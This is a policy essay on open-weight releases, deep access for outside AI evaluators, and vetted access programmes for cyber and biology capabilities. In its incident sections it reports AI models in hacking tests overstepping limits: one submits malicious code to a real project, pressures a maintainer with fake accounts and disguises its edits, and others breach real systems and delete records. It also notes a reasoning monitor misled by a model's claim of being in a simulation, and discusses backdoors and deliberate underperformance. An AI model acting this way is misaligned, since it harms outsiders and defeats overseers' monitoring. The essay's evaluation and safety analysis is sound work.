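Open models are especially valuable to people whom commercial providers have little reason to serve. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a broadcaster in northern New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. Farmers in East Africa can photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a phone signal, because the model is small enough to run on the phone. Hospitals and banks can adapt a model to confidential records without sending them to anyone else.

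Open models also put pressure on prices. Mozilla found that in August one open model cost 30% as much as Claude Fable 5 and scored only two points lower on a general index. Open models also reduce the risk that thousands of products will fail together because they all depend on one company's model. Kapoor and colleagues compare this danger to the Meltdown and Spectre flaws, which affected a large share of the world's computers because so many used the same makers' chips.

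Open weights let researchers do work that a closed provider's filters would block, such as simulating abusive behaviour online to study it. DeepSeek's R1 gave independent safety researchers a nearly frontier-level model to examine. But researchers also need to see a model's training data to know whether the model learned a bias from it, and none of the sixteen notable open releases Mozilla checked came with a full account of that data.

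The case for limits concerns a much smaller number of models. Diagnosing disease in a cassava leaf doesn't require a frontier model, so a rule that covered only the most capable models would preserve many of these benefits. The arguments from research and defence are harder to answer, because a safety researcher may need to study the strongest model, and a small software company that can't join a vetted programme may want to use that model to check its own code.

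However, a developer that publishes weights has to settle any doubts about the model's safety before release or accept them permanently, and its tests can't give it confidence that the model is safe. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) quotes the researcher David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons that today's tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". Anthropic admitted that even after extensive testing it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help a moderately well-funded state develop weapons of mass destruction.

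Zhang also doubts that openness helps defenders as much as attackers, since an attacker needs only one working method while a defender has to guard against them all. Defenders have the advantage that one repair can protect everyone who installs it. The size of that advantage depends on how quickly people install repairs, and old hospital equipment may go years without any.

Limits are therefore easiest to justify for the first downloadable model with a particular dangerous ability, and much harder once an equally capable model is free to download.

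### Between closed and open

A developer can offer a model through an API first and publish the weights later if it finds no serious problem. It can also let customers fine-tune the hosted model. Casper and colleagues suggest that a developer preparing an open release might leave fine-tuning unrestricted, because malicious customers would then have no reason to hide what they were doing. The developer would learn how people misuse the model while it could still cancel the release. But someone planning a serious attack has a good reason to wait for the weights.

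Split deployment would let users run most of a model on their own computers while the developer's server runs the rest. The computer and the server have to communicate for every token, which makes the model slower. Attackers can easily reconstruct the missing part if it is small, and it isn't known how hard a larger part would be to reconstruct. Another scheme would let people run a model while its weights stay encrypted, but current methods can handle only tens of millions of parameters, and gpt-oss-120b has more than a thousand times as many.

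Özcan and colleagues propose letting only approved researchers download models that are too risky to release to everyone but clearly useful to science. Medical databases such as UK Biobank already vet researchers and require them to protect the data. The leak of Meta's LLaMA models shows that this arrangement can fail. A sandbox is safer, because researchers can experiment with the model on someone else's machines without taking a copy of the weights.

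Companies could also tie release to test results. Many already have policies under which a model that exceeds a set level of dangerous ability gets stronger safeguards, goes only to verified users or stays unreleased. The results depend partly on what kind of attacker the testers imagine. Zhang recommends that they specify the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, equipment, money and time before testing. A model might be safe to publish if the worst plausible attacker has a laptop and a month, but not if the attacker has a laboratory and five years. OpenAI stated its assumptions about skill and money when it tested gpt-oss, so outsiders can at least judge whether they were too optimistic. A threshold also means little unless the company has to show that it applied the threshold. Özcan and colleagues note that Meta published Llama 4 without any public assessment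 against its own safety policy.

Licence terms add little protection by themselves. Meta's licence forbade military use, yet people allegedly used its models for Chinese military purposes. A developer usually can't tell when someone breaks the terms, and a criminal or a foreign army has no reason to fear a lawsuit. Licences may influence established companies, which have reputations and assets to lose, but those companies are not the main worry. Hosting sites can remove models that break their rules, but there are so many altered copies that they struggle to find them all. Developers can hide an identifying mark in the weights to trace copies, but ordinary changes such as fine-tuning or compressing the model often make the mark undetectable.

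## Deep access for outside evaluators and researchers

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can examine every part of it. People who test a closed model depend on its owner for access, and they usually ask for more than a paying customer gets. They may want a version without safeguards, measurements from inside the model, or records of how the company trained it. Such access can reveal dangers that ordinary use would not, but it also lets outsiders do more harm than a customer could, deliberately or by accident.

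### What outputs alone can miss

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that testers who can only send requests and read answers see too little of a model. Testers can't try every possible request, so they have to guess which ones matter, and their guesses shape the results. They are especially likely to miss a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a request contains a certain trigger. If the trigger were three words in a row from a vocabulary of 50,000, there would be 125 trillion possibilities, and a million tests would cover fewer than one in 100 million of them.

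Rare failures cause a similar problem. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to some request once in 10,000 tries. A thousand tests would miss it about 90% of the time, but if users sent the request ten million times, they would get a dangerous answer about 1,000 times. A tester who could look up the probability of any token could calculate the chance of a particular dangerous answer directly by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens.

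Safeguards also hide what a model can do. When the public version refuses to help with a weapon, the tester can't be sure whether the model lacks the knowledge or a filter stopped the answer. This matters because an attacker may get past the filter. Casper and colleagues point out that black-box testers can't examine the filters separately from the model. Limits on requests per customer can also leave testers with too few results to draw conclusions.

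Deeper access makes other tests possible. A tester who can fine-tune a model can check whether a little training brings out an ability it had not shown before. A tester with access to gradients can calculate which changes to a request would most increase the chance of a forbidden answer, instead of guessing. Documents help too. If they show that the training data included many virology papers, a tester knows to check the model's abilities in virology. Casper and colleagues call access to this kind of information "outside-the-box" access.

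*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit. Black-box tests are easy to repeat, their results reflect how the system behaves in practice, and the access carries less risk than deeper forms. The two papers agree more than their titles suggest. A black-box test can prove that a model does something dangerous, but a test that finds nothing is much weaker evidence that the model doesn't. However, the evidence for white-box testing comes mainly from open models. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that outside evaluators had not yet tried it on a closed one.

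### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues combine depth of access with information and time to define three levels. Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Answers and chain of thought, a helpful-only version, classifiers on or off | The model's standing instructions, its safeguards, brief statements about the company's own tests | At least 20 business days |
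| AL2 | Fine-tuning, log-probabilities, the classifiers' responses | Settings used to run the model, a detailed description of the company's test methods | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | All activations and gradients, fine-tuning towards a goal the tester chooses, the classifiers themselves | A breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports, filter thresholds | More than 20 business days |

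AL1 might suit a minor update. For example, a tester could ask the helpful-only versions of the old and new models the same biology questions, and read their reasoning to see whether wrong answers came from ignorance. AL2 might suit a large jump in ability. The tester could fine-tune the model on solved hacking exercises and measure how much it improved. AL3 is for cases where the decision to release a model depends on the test result. The tester could search the model's activations for signs that it was deliberately underperforming.

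Companies have often given outside evaluators less than AL1, at least in the time allowed for testing. Evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. When METR tested an OpenAI model, OpenAI told METR that its findings did not contradict the company's internal results, which is the kind of brief statement AL1 calls for. OpenAI and Anthropic gave British and American government testers more access, closer to AL2, including several versions of their safeguards, classifier scores and known weaknesses.

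A company can choose a different level for each column, but a high level in one doesn't always make up for a low level in another. A tester with only a week can't make much use of a thousand pages of documents, and even a complete description of the training data won't make a backdoor easy to find from the model's outputs. Log-probabilities can partly make up for a short test, because the tester needs fewer samples. Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 achievable now without significant security risks, though they had to judge current practice from public documents.

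### RUSI's ratings

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, set out which kinds of access create which risks. Their report for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, describes seven types of access:

- sending requests and reading the answers
- reading the model's internals
- changing the model's internals
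- seeing or changing its configuration, such as its standing instructions
- seeing the data used to train and test it
- using the tools and outside connections attached to it
- reaching the servers and hardware that run it

They rate these types of access against seven security risks and against weaponisation, the use of a model to cause real-world harm. They treat weaponisation as a possible outcome of the other risks. A high rating means an attack would be much harder without that access, medium means the access helps meaningfully, and low means it helps only a little or indirectly. The ratings for sending requests and for changing internals show how much the types differ.

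| Risk | Sending requests | Changing internals |
|---|---|---|
| Model theft, including distillation | Medium | Medium |
| Capability reconstruction (learning enough to build a similar model) | Low | Not applicable |
| Model manipulation | Not applicable | High |
| Safety bypass, including jailbreaks | High | High |
| Accidental exposure of sensitive information | Low | Medium |
| Credential compromise (stolen passwords or keys) | Medium | Medium |
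| Access persistence (access that outlasts the test) | Medium | High |
| Weaponisation | Medium | High |

Someone who can only send requests can still collect answers for distillation, so the theft rating is medium. The rating for capability reconstruction is low because answers reveal little about how the company built the model. The rating for safety bypass is high because an attacker can jailbreak a model with requests alone, and companies often ask testers to find jailbreaks. The low rating for accidental exposure is harder to accept, since a leaked list of working jailbreaks would help every attacker who saw it.

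Changing a model's internals has four high ratings and is the riskiest type of access overall. Someone with this access can train away refusals or insert a backdoor. Unlike a jailbreak, which ends with the conversation, a change to the weights stays and affects everyone who later uses that copy. If the provider makes a separate copy for the test and deletes it afterwards, a backdoor never reaches customers, though the tester could still misuse the altered copy before it is deleted.

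The ratings describe what each kind of access makes possible, not how much an evaluator adds to existing risk. Anyone can send requests to a model that is already on sale, so letting an evaluator do the same adds risk mainly when the safeguards are off or the model is unreleased.

Hurel and colleagues based the ratings on published research, reported incidents, and three online workshops (October to December 2025) and consultations that together involved 39 experts. Google funded the project, and staff from frontier AI companies took part alongside evaluators. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative and acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical. Many of the report's real examples don't involve evaluators. In one, thieves stole a sales chatbot's access tokens and used them to reach its customers' data. The framework is therefore more useful as a checklist than as a measurement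 of how often evaluators cause harm.

### Controls on testers and their tools

Many of the recommended controls come from ordinary computer security. A provider can give each tester a separate account that requires a physical security key, gives access only to what the test needs (a rule called least privilege) and expires on the last day of the test. A stolen password is then less useful, and nobody has to remember to close the account. Companies in other industries already use such accounts for auditors, along with non-disclosure agreements and records of what each auditor did.

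Logging sessions helps a company investigate theft or misuse, but it can make the test less independent. A company that reads every request learns the test questions, and Casper and colleagues warn that a developer who knows the tests can change a model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. As a compromise, a third party could keep the logs and open them only after a security alert.

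To protect the weights, a provider can run the tester's analysis on its own servers and return only the results. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access. Suppose a tester wants to examine one layer of a model on 1,000 prompts of 500 tokens each. If the layer produces 10,000 numbers per token, at two bytes each, the activations come to 10 gigabytes. Instead of downloading them, the tester could send the server a small program that returns one score per prompt, so that only 1,000 numbers leave the server. The provider still has to limit what testers can measure, because activations and gradients can help someone reconstruct parts of a model, as log-probabilities once did.

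Secure enclaves, the protected chip areas used in confidential computing, could hide the model from the tester and the test questions from the company. Zero-knowledge proofs would let a company prove a fact about its training data without showing the data. Neither is ready for routine use on frontier models. Charnock and colleagues report that enclaves still require all parties to be online at the same time, and that such privacy tools need to handle large computations more efficiently.

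Hurel and colleagues suggest that contracts should require evaluators to report a dangerous ability to the developer within a fixed number of hours. They also list safe harbours, in which a company promises not to punish researchers who act in good faith and follow agreed rules. Without one, a researcher who looks for jailbreaks may be breaking the company's terms of use, and could lose an account or face a lawsuit for reporting a real weakness. Independent researchers have no contract with the company, so they would need a public promise. A company can waive only its own legal claims, so a third party whose computer is damaged by a test could still sue.

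### When a test harms outsiders

The RUSI report focuses on people who exploit their access or handle it carelessly. It mostly leaves out harm that starts with the model's own behaviour, which occurred two months later in a hacking test by AISI. To compare two simulated networks, AISI had seven models, including Claude Mythos 5, search them for a protected piece of data. The models had internet access during the 122 runs, and the developers' hacking classifiers were off.

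On July 28, 2026, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff soon found the malicious code that Mythos 5 had submitted to a real software project, and they stopped every run within an hour of the alert. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 actions outside the limits of the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

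The agent that submitted the code researched the project's maintainers, then used fake accounts to pressure one of them. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. An agent also left public messages offering to work with others on the same task, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. The runs were therefore not independent, so nine in 43 is a poor guide to how often Mythos 5 would do this elsewhere.

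A human reviewer rejected the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases the margin between success and failure was small and depended on people being careful.

The test's design contributed to the attacks. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and mistakes in some prompts led them to conclude that the task had no permitted solution. Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given the open internet and missing classifiers. But better instructions might not have prevented them. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

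Other tests did breach real systems. Anthropic (2026) describes four incidents in hacking tests that one outside partner built. The prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. In one test, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public site from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. In another test, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

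This kind of harm can go unnoticed for months. One of the four incidents happened in January 2026. Anthropic missed it in a search of about 141,000 transcripts and found it only in August. A tester can therefore follow every rule about passwords and confidentiality and still unknowingly damage a stranger's systems.

Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models and later resumed them under new conditions. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) sets out these conditions. Testers should by default use a sealed environment with no internet access and check it before every test. They should first have the model try to escape the environment, under close supervision, and confirm that the task has a solution. The prompt should list the allowed targets, and a live monitor should end any run that goes beyond them.

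One type of monitor that Anthropic tried on the old transcripts relied on the model's written reasoning. It would have missed the PyPI attack, because Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation and the monitor treated this as true. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught such behaviour. Anthropic therefore asks testers to watch actions and network traffic as well as reasoning.

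AISI also paused its riskiest hacking tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) reported on October 1 that most testing could resume, with tighter internet controls, live monitoring and redesigned tests. Internet access is no longer standard in AISI's hacking tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Testing without it is safer but less realistic, since a real attacker can look things up and download tools. A test could allow downloads only from a few approved sites, but might then miss some abilities. In its October follow-up, AISI (2026) said that test environments must prevent harm however a model behaves.

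### What the EU Code requires

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act. Developers who sign it commit to giving independent evaluators adequate access, information, time and resources. Where appropriate, this includes access to a model's internals and to versions without safeguards. The Code recognises three standards for what is "appropriate": best practice, the state of the art, and more innovative methods. It doesn't specify which kinds of access meet each standard.

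Charnock and colleagues match the three standards to AL1, AL2 and AL3, which would make AL1 the minimum. Under the Code, signatories are to give the version of a model with the fewest safeguards, along with its chain of thought, to evaluators who monitor the model after its release. As part of their argument, Charnock and colleagues infer that evaluators should probably get the same access before release, because the costs and security risks are similar. A company could reply that an unreleased model needs more protection. Charnock and colleagues accept that the Code is open to interpretation and that following best practice may not be enough to comply.

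Defining the minimum by best practice also gives companies some control over it. If every developer offered only black-box access, that would remain the accepted practice, and companies have an interest in that outcome. Casper and colleagues recall that in 2021, while lobbying the EU over the AI Act, Google argued that there would always be better ways to check an AI system, such as testing its inputs and outputs, than direct access to its source code. They call the claim unsubstantiated.

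The Code is clearer about time, treating at least 20 business days as appropriate for most tests. Evaluators had only a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Companies can reasonably object that a model may change so much in four weeks that the version evaluators examined is no longer the one customers get. Repeating the most important tests on the final version would reduce this problem without restarting the whole evaluation.

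A company can give evaluators much more access when it wants to. For an independent investigation of the four incidents, Anthropic agreed to give METR wide access to transcripts for eight weeks, with the option of an extension, and to let employees share confidential information. But this access depends on Anthropic's agreement. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that even AISI, a government body, has no legal power to make companies share their models. An evaluator that relies on a company's consent has to consider whether demanding deeper access or writing a harsh report will stop the company from inviting it back.

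## Vetted access to the strongest capabilities

Under vetted access, which companies often call trusted access, an AI company checks who users are and what they plan to do, then gives them a capability before everyone else or with fewer restrictions. These users are mainly security specialists looking for flaws in software. Outside evaluators also get models without the usual safeguards, but their purpose is to test the models.

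Suppose an AI model can find a flaw in a web browser that everyone has missed. If the AI company releases the model to the public, criminals and the browser's makers can start looking for the flaw on the same day. If the browser's makers get the model six months earlier, they can fix the flaw and update users' browsers before the public release. This works only if the makers fix flaws quickly and attackers don't get a comparable model too soon. Those with early access must also keep outsiders from using it, and the AI company must give access to the people who maintain the most important software.

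### A short list and an open application

Anthropic began by giving Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations it had chosen itself (early reports said 40), so that they could search their own systems and open-source software for flaws. It announced this programme, Project Glasswing, on April 7, 2026. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use, after which members would pay $25 per million tokens they sent and $125 per million the model generated.

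In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in industries such as power, water and health care. It looked for organisations whose software many others rely on. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a major attack on most of the members could affect more than 100 million people.

OpenAI invited applications to its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, which began in February 2026. In April, the company announced that it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It argued in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it should not "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It preferred objective criteria, such as proof of identity, and wanted to automate more of the checks over time.

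The two programmes were more alike than they look from the numbers. Most people in OpenAI's programme got an ordinary model that refused less often. OpenAI first gave GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version trained for security work, to a limited group of vetted companies and researchers. In May it offered GPT-5.5-Cyber only to defenders of critical infrastructure.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates what each level of access added. When a user asked for a program that exploits a published flaw in web software, the default GPT-5.5 refused. The version for approved defenders wrote the program but refused a request to run it against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber accepted that request, built a tool for attacking the site and reported a successful trial on a local test service. The request named the website but gave no evidence that its owner had agreed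 to the test, so OpenAI was relying on the checks it had made before granting access.

### The programmes in December 2026

The two designs have since become more alike. In October, Anthropic let security professionals apply for access to its strongest models through three tiers, and it is moving Glasswing's members into the highest one. OpenAI divided its programme, now part of a larger one called Daybreak, into two tiers in August. The table draws on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* and OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026).

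| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Basic tier | Defense Access: investigating break-ins, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Daybreak Blue: general models without the usual hacking filters |
| Higher tiers | Red Team Access: authorised test attacks and writing exploits. Specialized Access: test attacks on systems such as power grids and bank transfers | Daybreak Red: models trained for advanced security research and testing |
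| Individuals | Basic tier only | Both tiers, with approval |
| Account security | Login that resists phishing, required in the higher tiers now and in the basic tier from December 15 | Hardware security keys for individual accounts since September 1 |
| Monitoring | Anthropic keeps records of use, with some exemptions | OpenAI monitors use |

OpenAI tested the models in its access tiers on advanced requests, such as combining several flaws into one attack. The public GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of the requests and the Daybreak Blue version 2%, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, available in Daybreak Red, completed 95%. Removing the filters outside the model made little difference here because the model itself still refused. Daybreak Blue is useful for work such as malware analysis, but a professional who tests a client's defences by attacking them will probably need Daybreak Red. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber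 defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had complained of frequent refusals.

On November 5, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, which it rates "Critical" for hacking ability, a level its earlier security models had not reached. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026), only selected Daybreak Red customers can use it so far, though OpenAI plans to give all of them access. OpenAI first argued for broad access but is now releasing its most dangerous model much as Anthropic first released Mythos.

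Both companies still forbid harmful uses. Anthropic's banned uses at every tier include extortion, interfering with elections and flooding a website with traffic to shut it down. OpenAI's terms limit access to a customer's own staff and forbid sharing or selling it without written permission. Either company can withdraw access at its sole discretion, and OpenAI can do so without a refund. A customer who breaks OpenAI's terms has to cover any resulting third-party claims against OpenAI.

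Even with trustworthy users, a model with fewer safeguards can do harm on its own. OpenAI introduced its August tiers while investigating how its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. It said that GPT-5.6-Cyber was not involved, but it still urged members to use a setting that reviews risky actions before an agent carries them out.

### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

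Defenders in Project Glasswing found flaws quickly. By May 22, they had found more than 10,000 rated high or critical, the two most serious grades, according to Anthropic's May update on *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which runs and protects websites' connections, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

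Fixing the flaws was much slower, especially in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model flagged 6,202 suspected flaws as serious. Human experts checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 1,587 were real, of which 1,094 were serious. If the rest were equally reliable, almost 3,900 of the 6,202 would be real and serious.

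Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers by that date, and they had fixed 75, or 14%. The Cloud Security Alliance counted flaws of every severity and put the figure at 97 of 1,596, or 6%. Anthropic says the numbers are low partly because many of the reports were recent and it may have missed repairs that maintainers made without announcing them. It also says that maintainers were overwhelmed, and that some asked it to report flaws more slowly. Repairs took two weeks on average, though this presumably excludes flaws that were still unfixed.

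These figures cover the first six weeks, and many more repairs have probably followed. Companies can fix their own code faster. In three weeks, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a model anyone could buy access to, to fix over 2,100 flaws. Their speed suggests that the shortage of people to make repairs matters at least as much as access to the strongest model.

Publishing a patch also endangers anyone who hasn't installed it. The automated attack that Google described in November worked by studying newly published patches to learn what they fixed. Fortune (2026) had warned in April that AI could leave defenders exposed by finding and exploiting flaws so quickly. A head start therefore has to be long enough for programmers to write a patch and for users to install it.

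OpenAI used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla rated high severity, and Mozilla soon began releasing fixes. The model also turned 948 of 1,724 known Linux flaws into working attacks, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Defenders use such attacks to prove that a flaw matters and to test the fix, but criminals could use the same attacks to break in.

### How long the lead lasted

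Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* reports that when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, its security researcher Logan Graham expected other companies to match the model in six to eighteen months. In June, Anthropic shortened the forecast to six to twelve months, though by one measure OpenAI had already come close to matching the model.

The UK AI Security Institute had tested both companies' models on a simulated 32-step attack against a corporate network. Mythos Preview finished it in three of ten attempts. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released about two weeks after Project Glasswing began, finished it in two of ten, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders*. Ten attempts are too few to show which model was better. OpenAI later reported that GPT-5.6 Sol finished the same simulation seven times out of ten.

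The public could use GPT-5.5, but its safeguards blocked much of this ability. A criminal would have needed to bypass them, which took the institute's specialists six hours. In June, Anthropic also publicly released a Mythos-class model, Fable 5, with its own safeguards. Waiting for an open-weight model of similar ability would probably have taken about half a year.

Whether six months is enough depends on the slowest part of the work. Suppose defenders take a month to find a flaw, two weeks to confirm it and two weeks to repair it, and most users install the repair within three months. Most users are then safe after five months, before attackers get the model. If users take nine months to install it, as they might with equipment in a factory or hospital, attackers get the model while many systems are still vulnerable.

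Even a long head start for defenders will leave some flaws unrepaired, but it makes attacks harder, particularly against widely used programs, where the easiest flaws will have been fixed.

### Unauthorised access to Mythos Preview

Outsiders got into Mythos Preview on April 7, the day Anthropic announced it. Bloomberg found that members of a private Discord group had been using the model since then, and that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. According to Bloomberg's account, as relayed by Fortune (2026), the group guessed the model's online location with the help of information about Anthropic's habits that hackers had taken from Mercor, a company that supplies AI training data.

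Bloomberg reported that the group had used the model continuously but not for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating access through a supplier's systems and had found no effect on its own systems, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. Anthropic later described how contractors had gained two weeks of access with an API key. The dates match, so this was probably the same incident.

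None of the reports blames a Glasswing member. Anthropic had carefully chosen which organisations could use the model for defence, but people at a supplier could reach it by another route. Vetting customers doesn't protect a model from everyone else who can connect to it, including contractors who help train or test it.

The incident was also embarrassing because, as Tech Brew (2026) pointed out, the Discord group had the model before the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the US agency that helps protect civilian networks. Anthropic had briefed the agency about Mythos Preview, but the briefing didn't let the agency use the model to search for flaws.

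Members' accounts are becoming harder to misuse. Anthropic now requires members' API keys to expire within seven days, and will stop accepting API keys in the programme on December 15. In one of the thefts that Anthropic reported this year, people linked to ShinyHunters used a single stolen key for about three weeks. Under the seven-day limit, they would have had to steal another key within a week to continue.

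### What identity checks can do

An individual who applies to Anthropic's programme shows a passport or similar document and may have to take a live photograph. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. These checks make it harder to open several accounts under invented names, or to return under a new name after a ban. The company also knows whom to report to the police if a member attacks someone.

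Higher tiers require evidence about the applicant's work. A firm that tests other companies' defences can qualify for Red Team Access by showing recent public credit for discovering a flaw, or accreditation from a recognised body. A smaller firm without such proof needs a business registration at least a year old, two testers with professional certificates, public information about its services and evidence of a recent job. Criminals could forge some of this, but doing so would take time and leave more traces than giving a false name.

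The checks can be fast. AppSec Santa (2026) describes a security researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved the same afternoon. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and on Red Team Access within two weeks, although high demand has slowed Red Team decisions. Quick approval helps honest applicants but gives reviewers little time to investigate each applicant.

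Even a good vetting check turns away many honest people. Suppose 10,000 people apply, ten of them intend harm, and the check rejects nine of those ten along with 5% of the others. It would admit one dangerous person and turn away about 500 honest people, roughly 55 for every attacker kept out. These numbers are invented, but a check like this will reject more honest people than attackers wherever nearly all the applicants are honest. Asking for more proof might keep out the last attacker, but it would probably exclude more honest people too.

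An identity check can't stop a thief who takes over an approved account. It also can't stop an approved company from reselling access by letting strangers send requests through its account, though contracts forbid this and monitoring may detect it. A passport doesn't prove that its holder has permission to attack a particular network. An honest professional can also decide to misuse their access after being approved, or take a bribe. OpenAI accepts that its checks won't prevent all misuse and uses them alongside its other safeguards.

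To monitor members' work, Anthropic requires them to let it keep records, which may describe serious flaws that nobody has fixed. Anyone who stole these records would learn ways to break into other companies' systems. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep the records in cloud storage they control, and it already exempts some customers from the requirement.

Independent researchers and open-source maintainers can get Anthropic's Defense Access, but only organisations can get Red Team Access. A skilled freelancer may therefore have less access than a less skilled employee of a large testing firm. OpenAI accepts individuals in both tiers, so vetting does not require this restriction.

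### Sharing the results instead of the model

A company can also let defenders benefit from a model without giving them direct access to it. Since August, business customers have been able to scan their code with Mythos 5 through Claude Security. They receive a list of flaws and suggested repairs, but can't use Mythos to write an attack. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this is much safer than direct access, because a malicious user has fewer ways to steer the model.

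This could help a small hospital that has no security researchers and would gain little from a powerful model. But the results could also be misused. Anthropic intends the product for code that customers own, yet anyone can download open-source code, and a dishonest customer who managed to scan someone else's program would get a list of its weaknesses. They would still have to write the attack, though a less restricted model might help with that.

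Security firms can also pass the benefits on to their customers. OpenAI lets companies such as Cisco, IBM and CrowdStrike build its models into what they sell. Anthropic requires a separate approval for each product or service, and doesn't yet accept products in which customers can give the model their own instructions. Working through security firms lets a provider reach many more defenders, but the provider usually knows less about the people who benefit.

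### Biology

Vetted access also exists in the life sciences. Liu reports in *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1* that Anthropic announced a Life Sciences Verification Program alongside its programme for security. Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 are the same model, but Mythos has looser safeguards for vetted users in these two fields. OpenAI's counterpart for biology is GPT-Rosalind. Approval in one field doesn't carry over to the other, so a security firm that joins Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program is still subject to the usual biology safeguards.

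These programmes address the problem that the public safeguards block much legitimate research on viruses and toxins. A head start of a few months helps less in biology than in security, because vaccines take a long time to reach the public. The main reason for vetted access in biology is therefore to let researchers do useful work now.

The checks also have to be stricter, because one malicious member could do far more damage. Proof that someone works at a university is not enough, since many people there have no reason to work with dangerous viruses. The provider also needs to know what project the applicant is working on and who supervises it. A biologist outside a recognised institution would find this hard to prove, just as a freelance security tester does.

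### Who gets to be a defender

In June, Axios called Anthropic and OpenAI cybersecurity's "kingmakers", because their decisions about who gets their models could determine which security firms succeed. Organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. A firm that gets a powerful model early may find flaws that its competitors can't. The AI companies earn money from the customers they admit, so they have a commercial reason to favour large ones, even if they choose in good faith.

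Glasswing's launch partners were all large American companies or organisations. Anthropic's best argument for this choice is that a repair to widely used software protects everyone who installs it, so admitting Microsoft may protect more small businesses than admitting the businesses themselves. But Microsoft can't repair a program that a local water company wrote for its own pumps. O’Shei (2026) similarly objects in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* that large companies depend on open-source projects whose maintainers don't have corporate budgets for defence.

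Anthropic and OpenAI have both tried to reach smaller defenders. Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source security organisations in April and announced a $35 million fund in August. The fund provides Claude credits, which can help maintainers write repairs but can't pay them for reviewing those repairs. OpenAI's *Daybreak* offers defenders $1 billion in credits. OpenAI security researcher Fouad Matin told reporters that "no one should be in the business of picking winners and losers" (Axios, *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*), but OpenAI still had to choose who would get GPT-6 Cyber first.

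An organisation's location also affects its chances of getting access. The June expansion took Glasswing beyond the United States, and SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) relays a report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also got access. But Anthropic considers a country's legal environment and the risk that someone could force a member to hand over its access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve armies, intelligence agencies or the police, and reviews applications for the top tier with the US government. A hospital software company could therefore miss out on access because of what its government might do, even if its own conduct is excellent.

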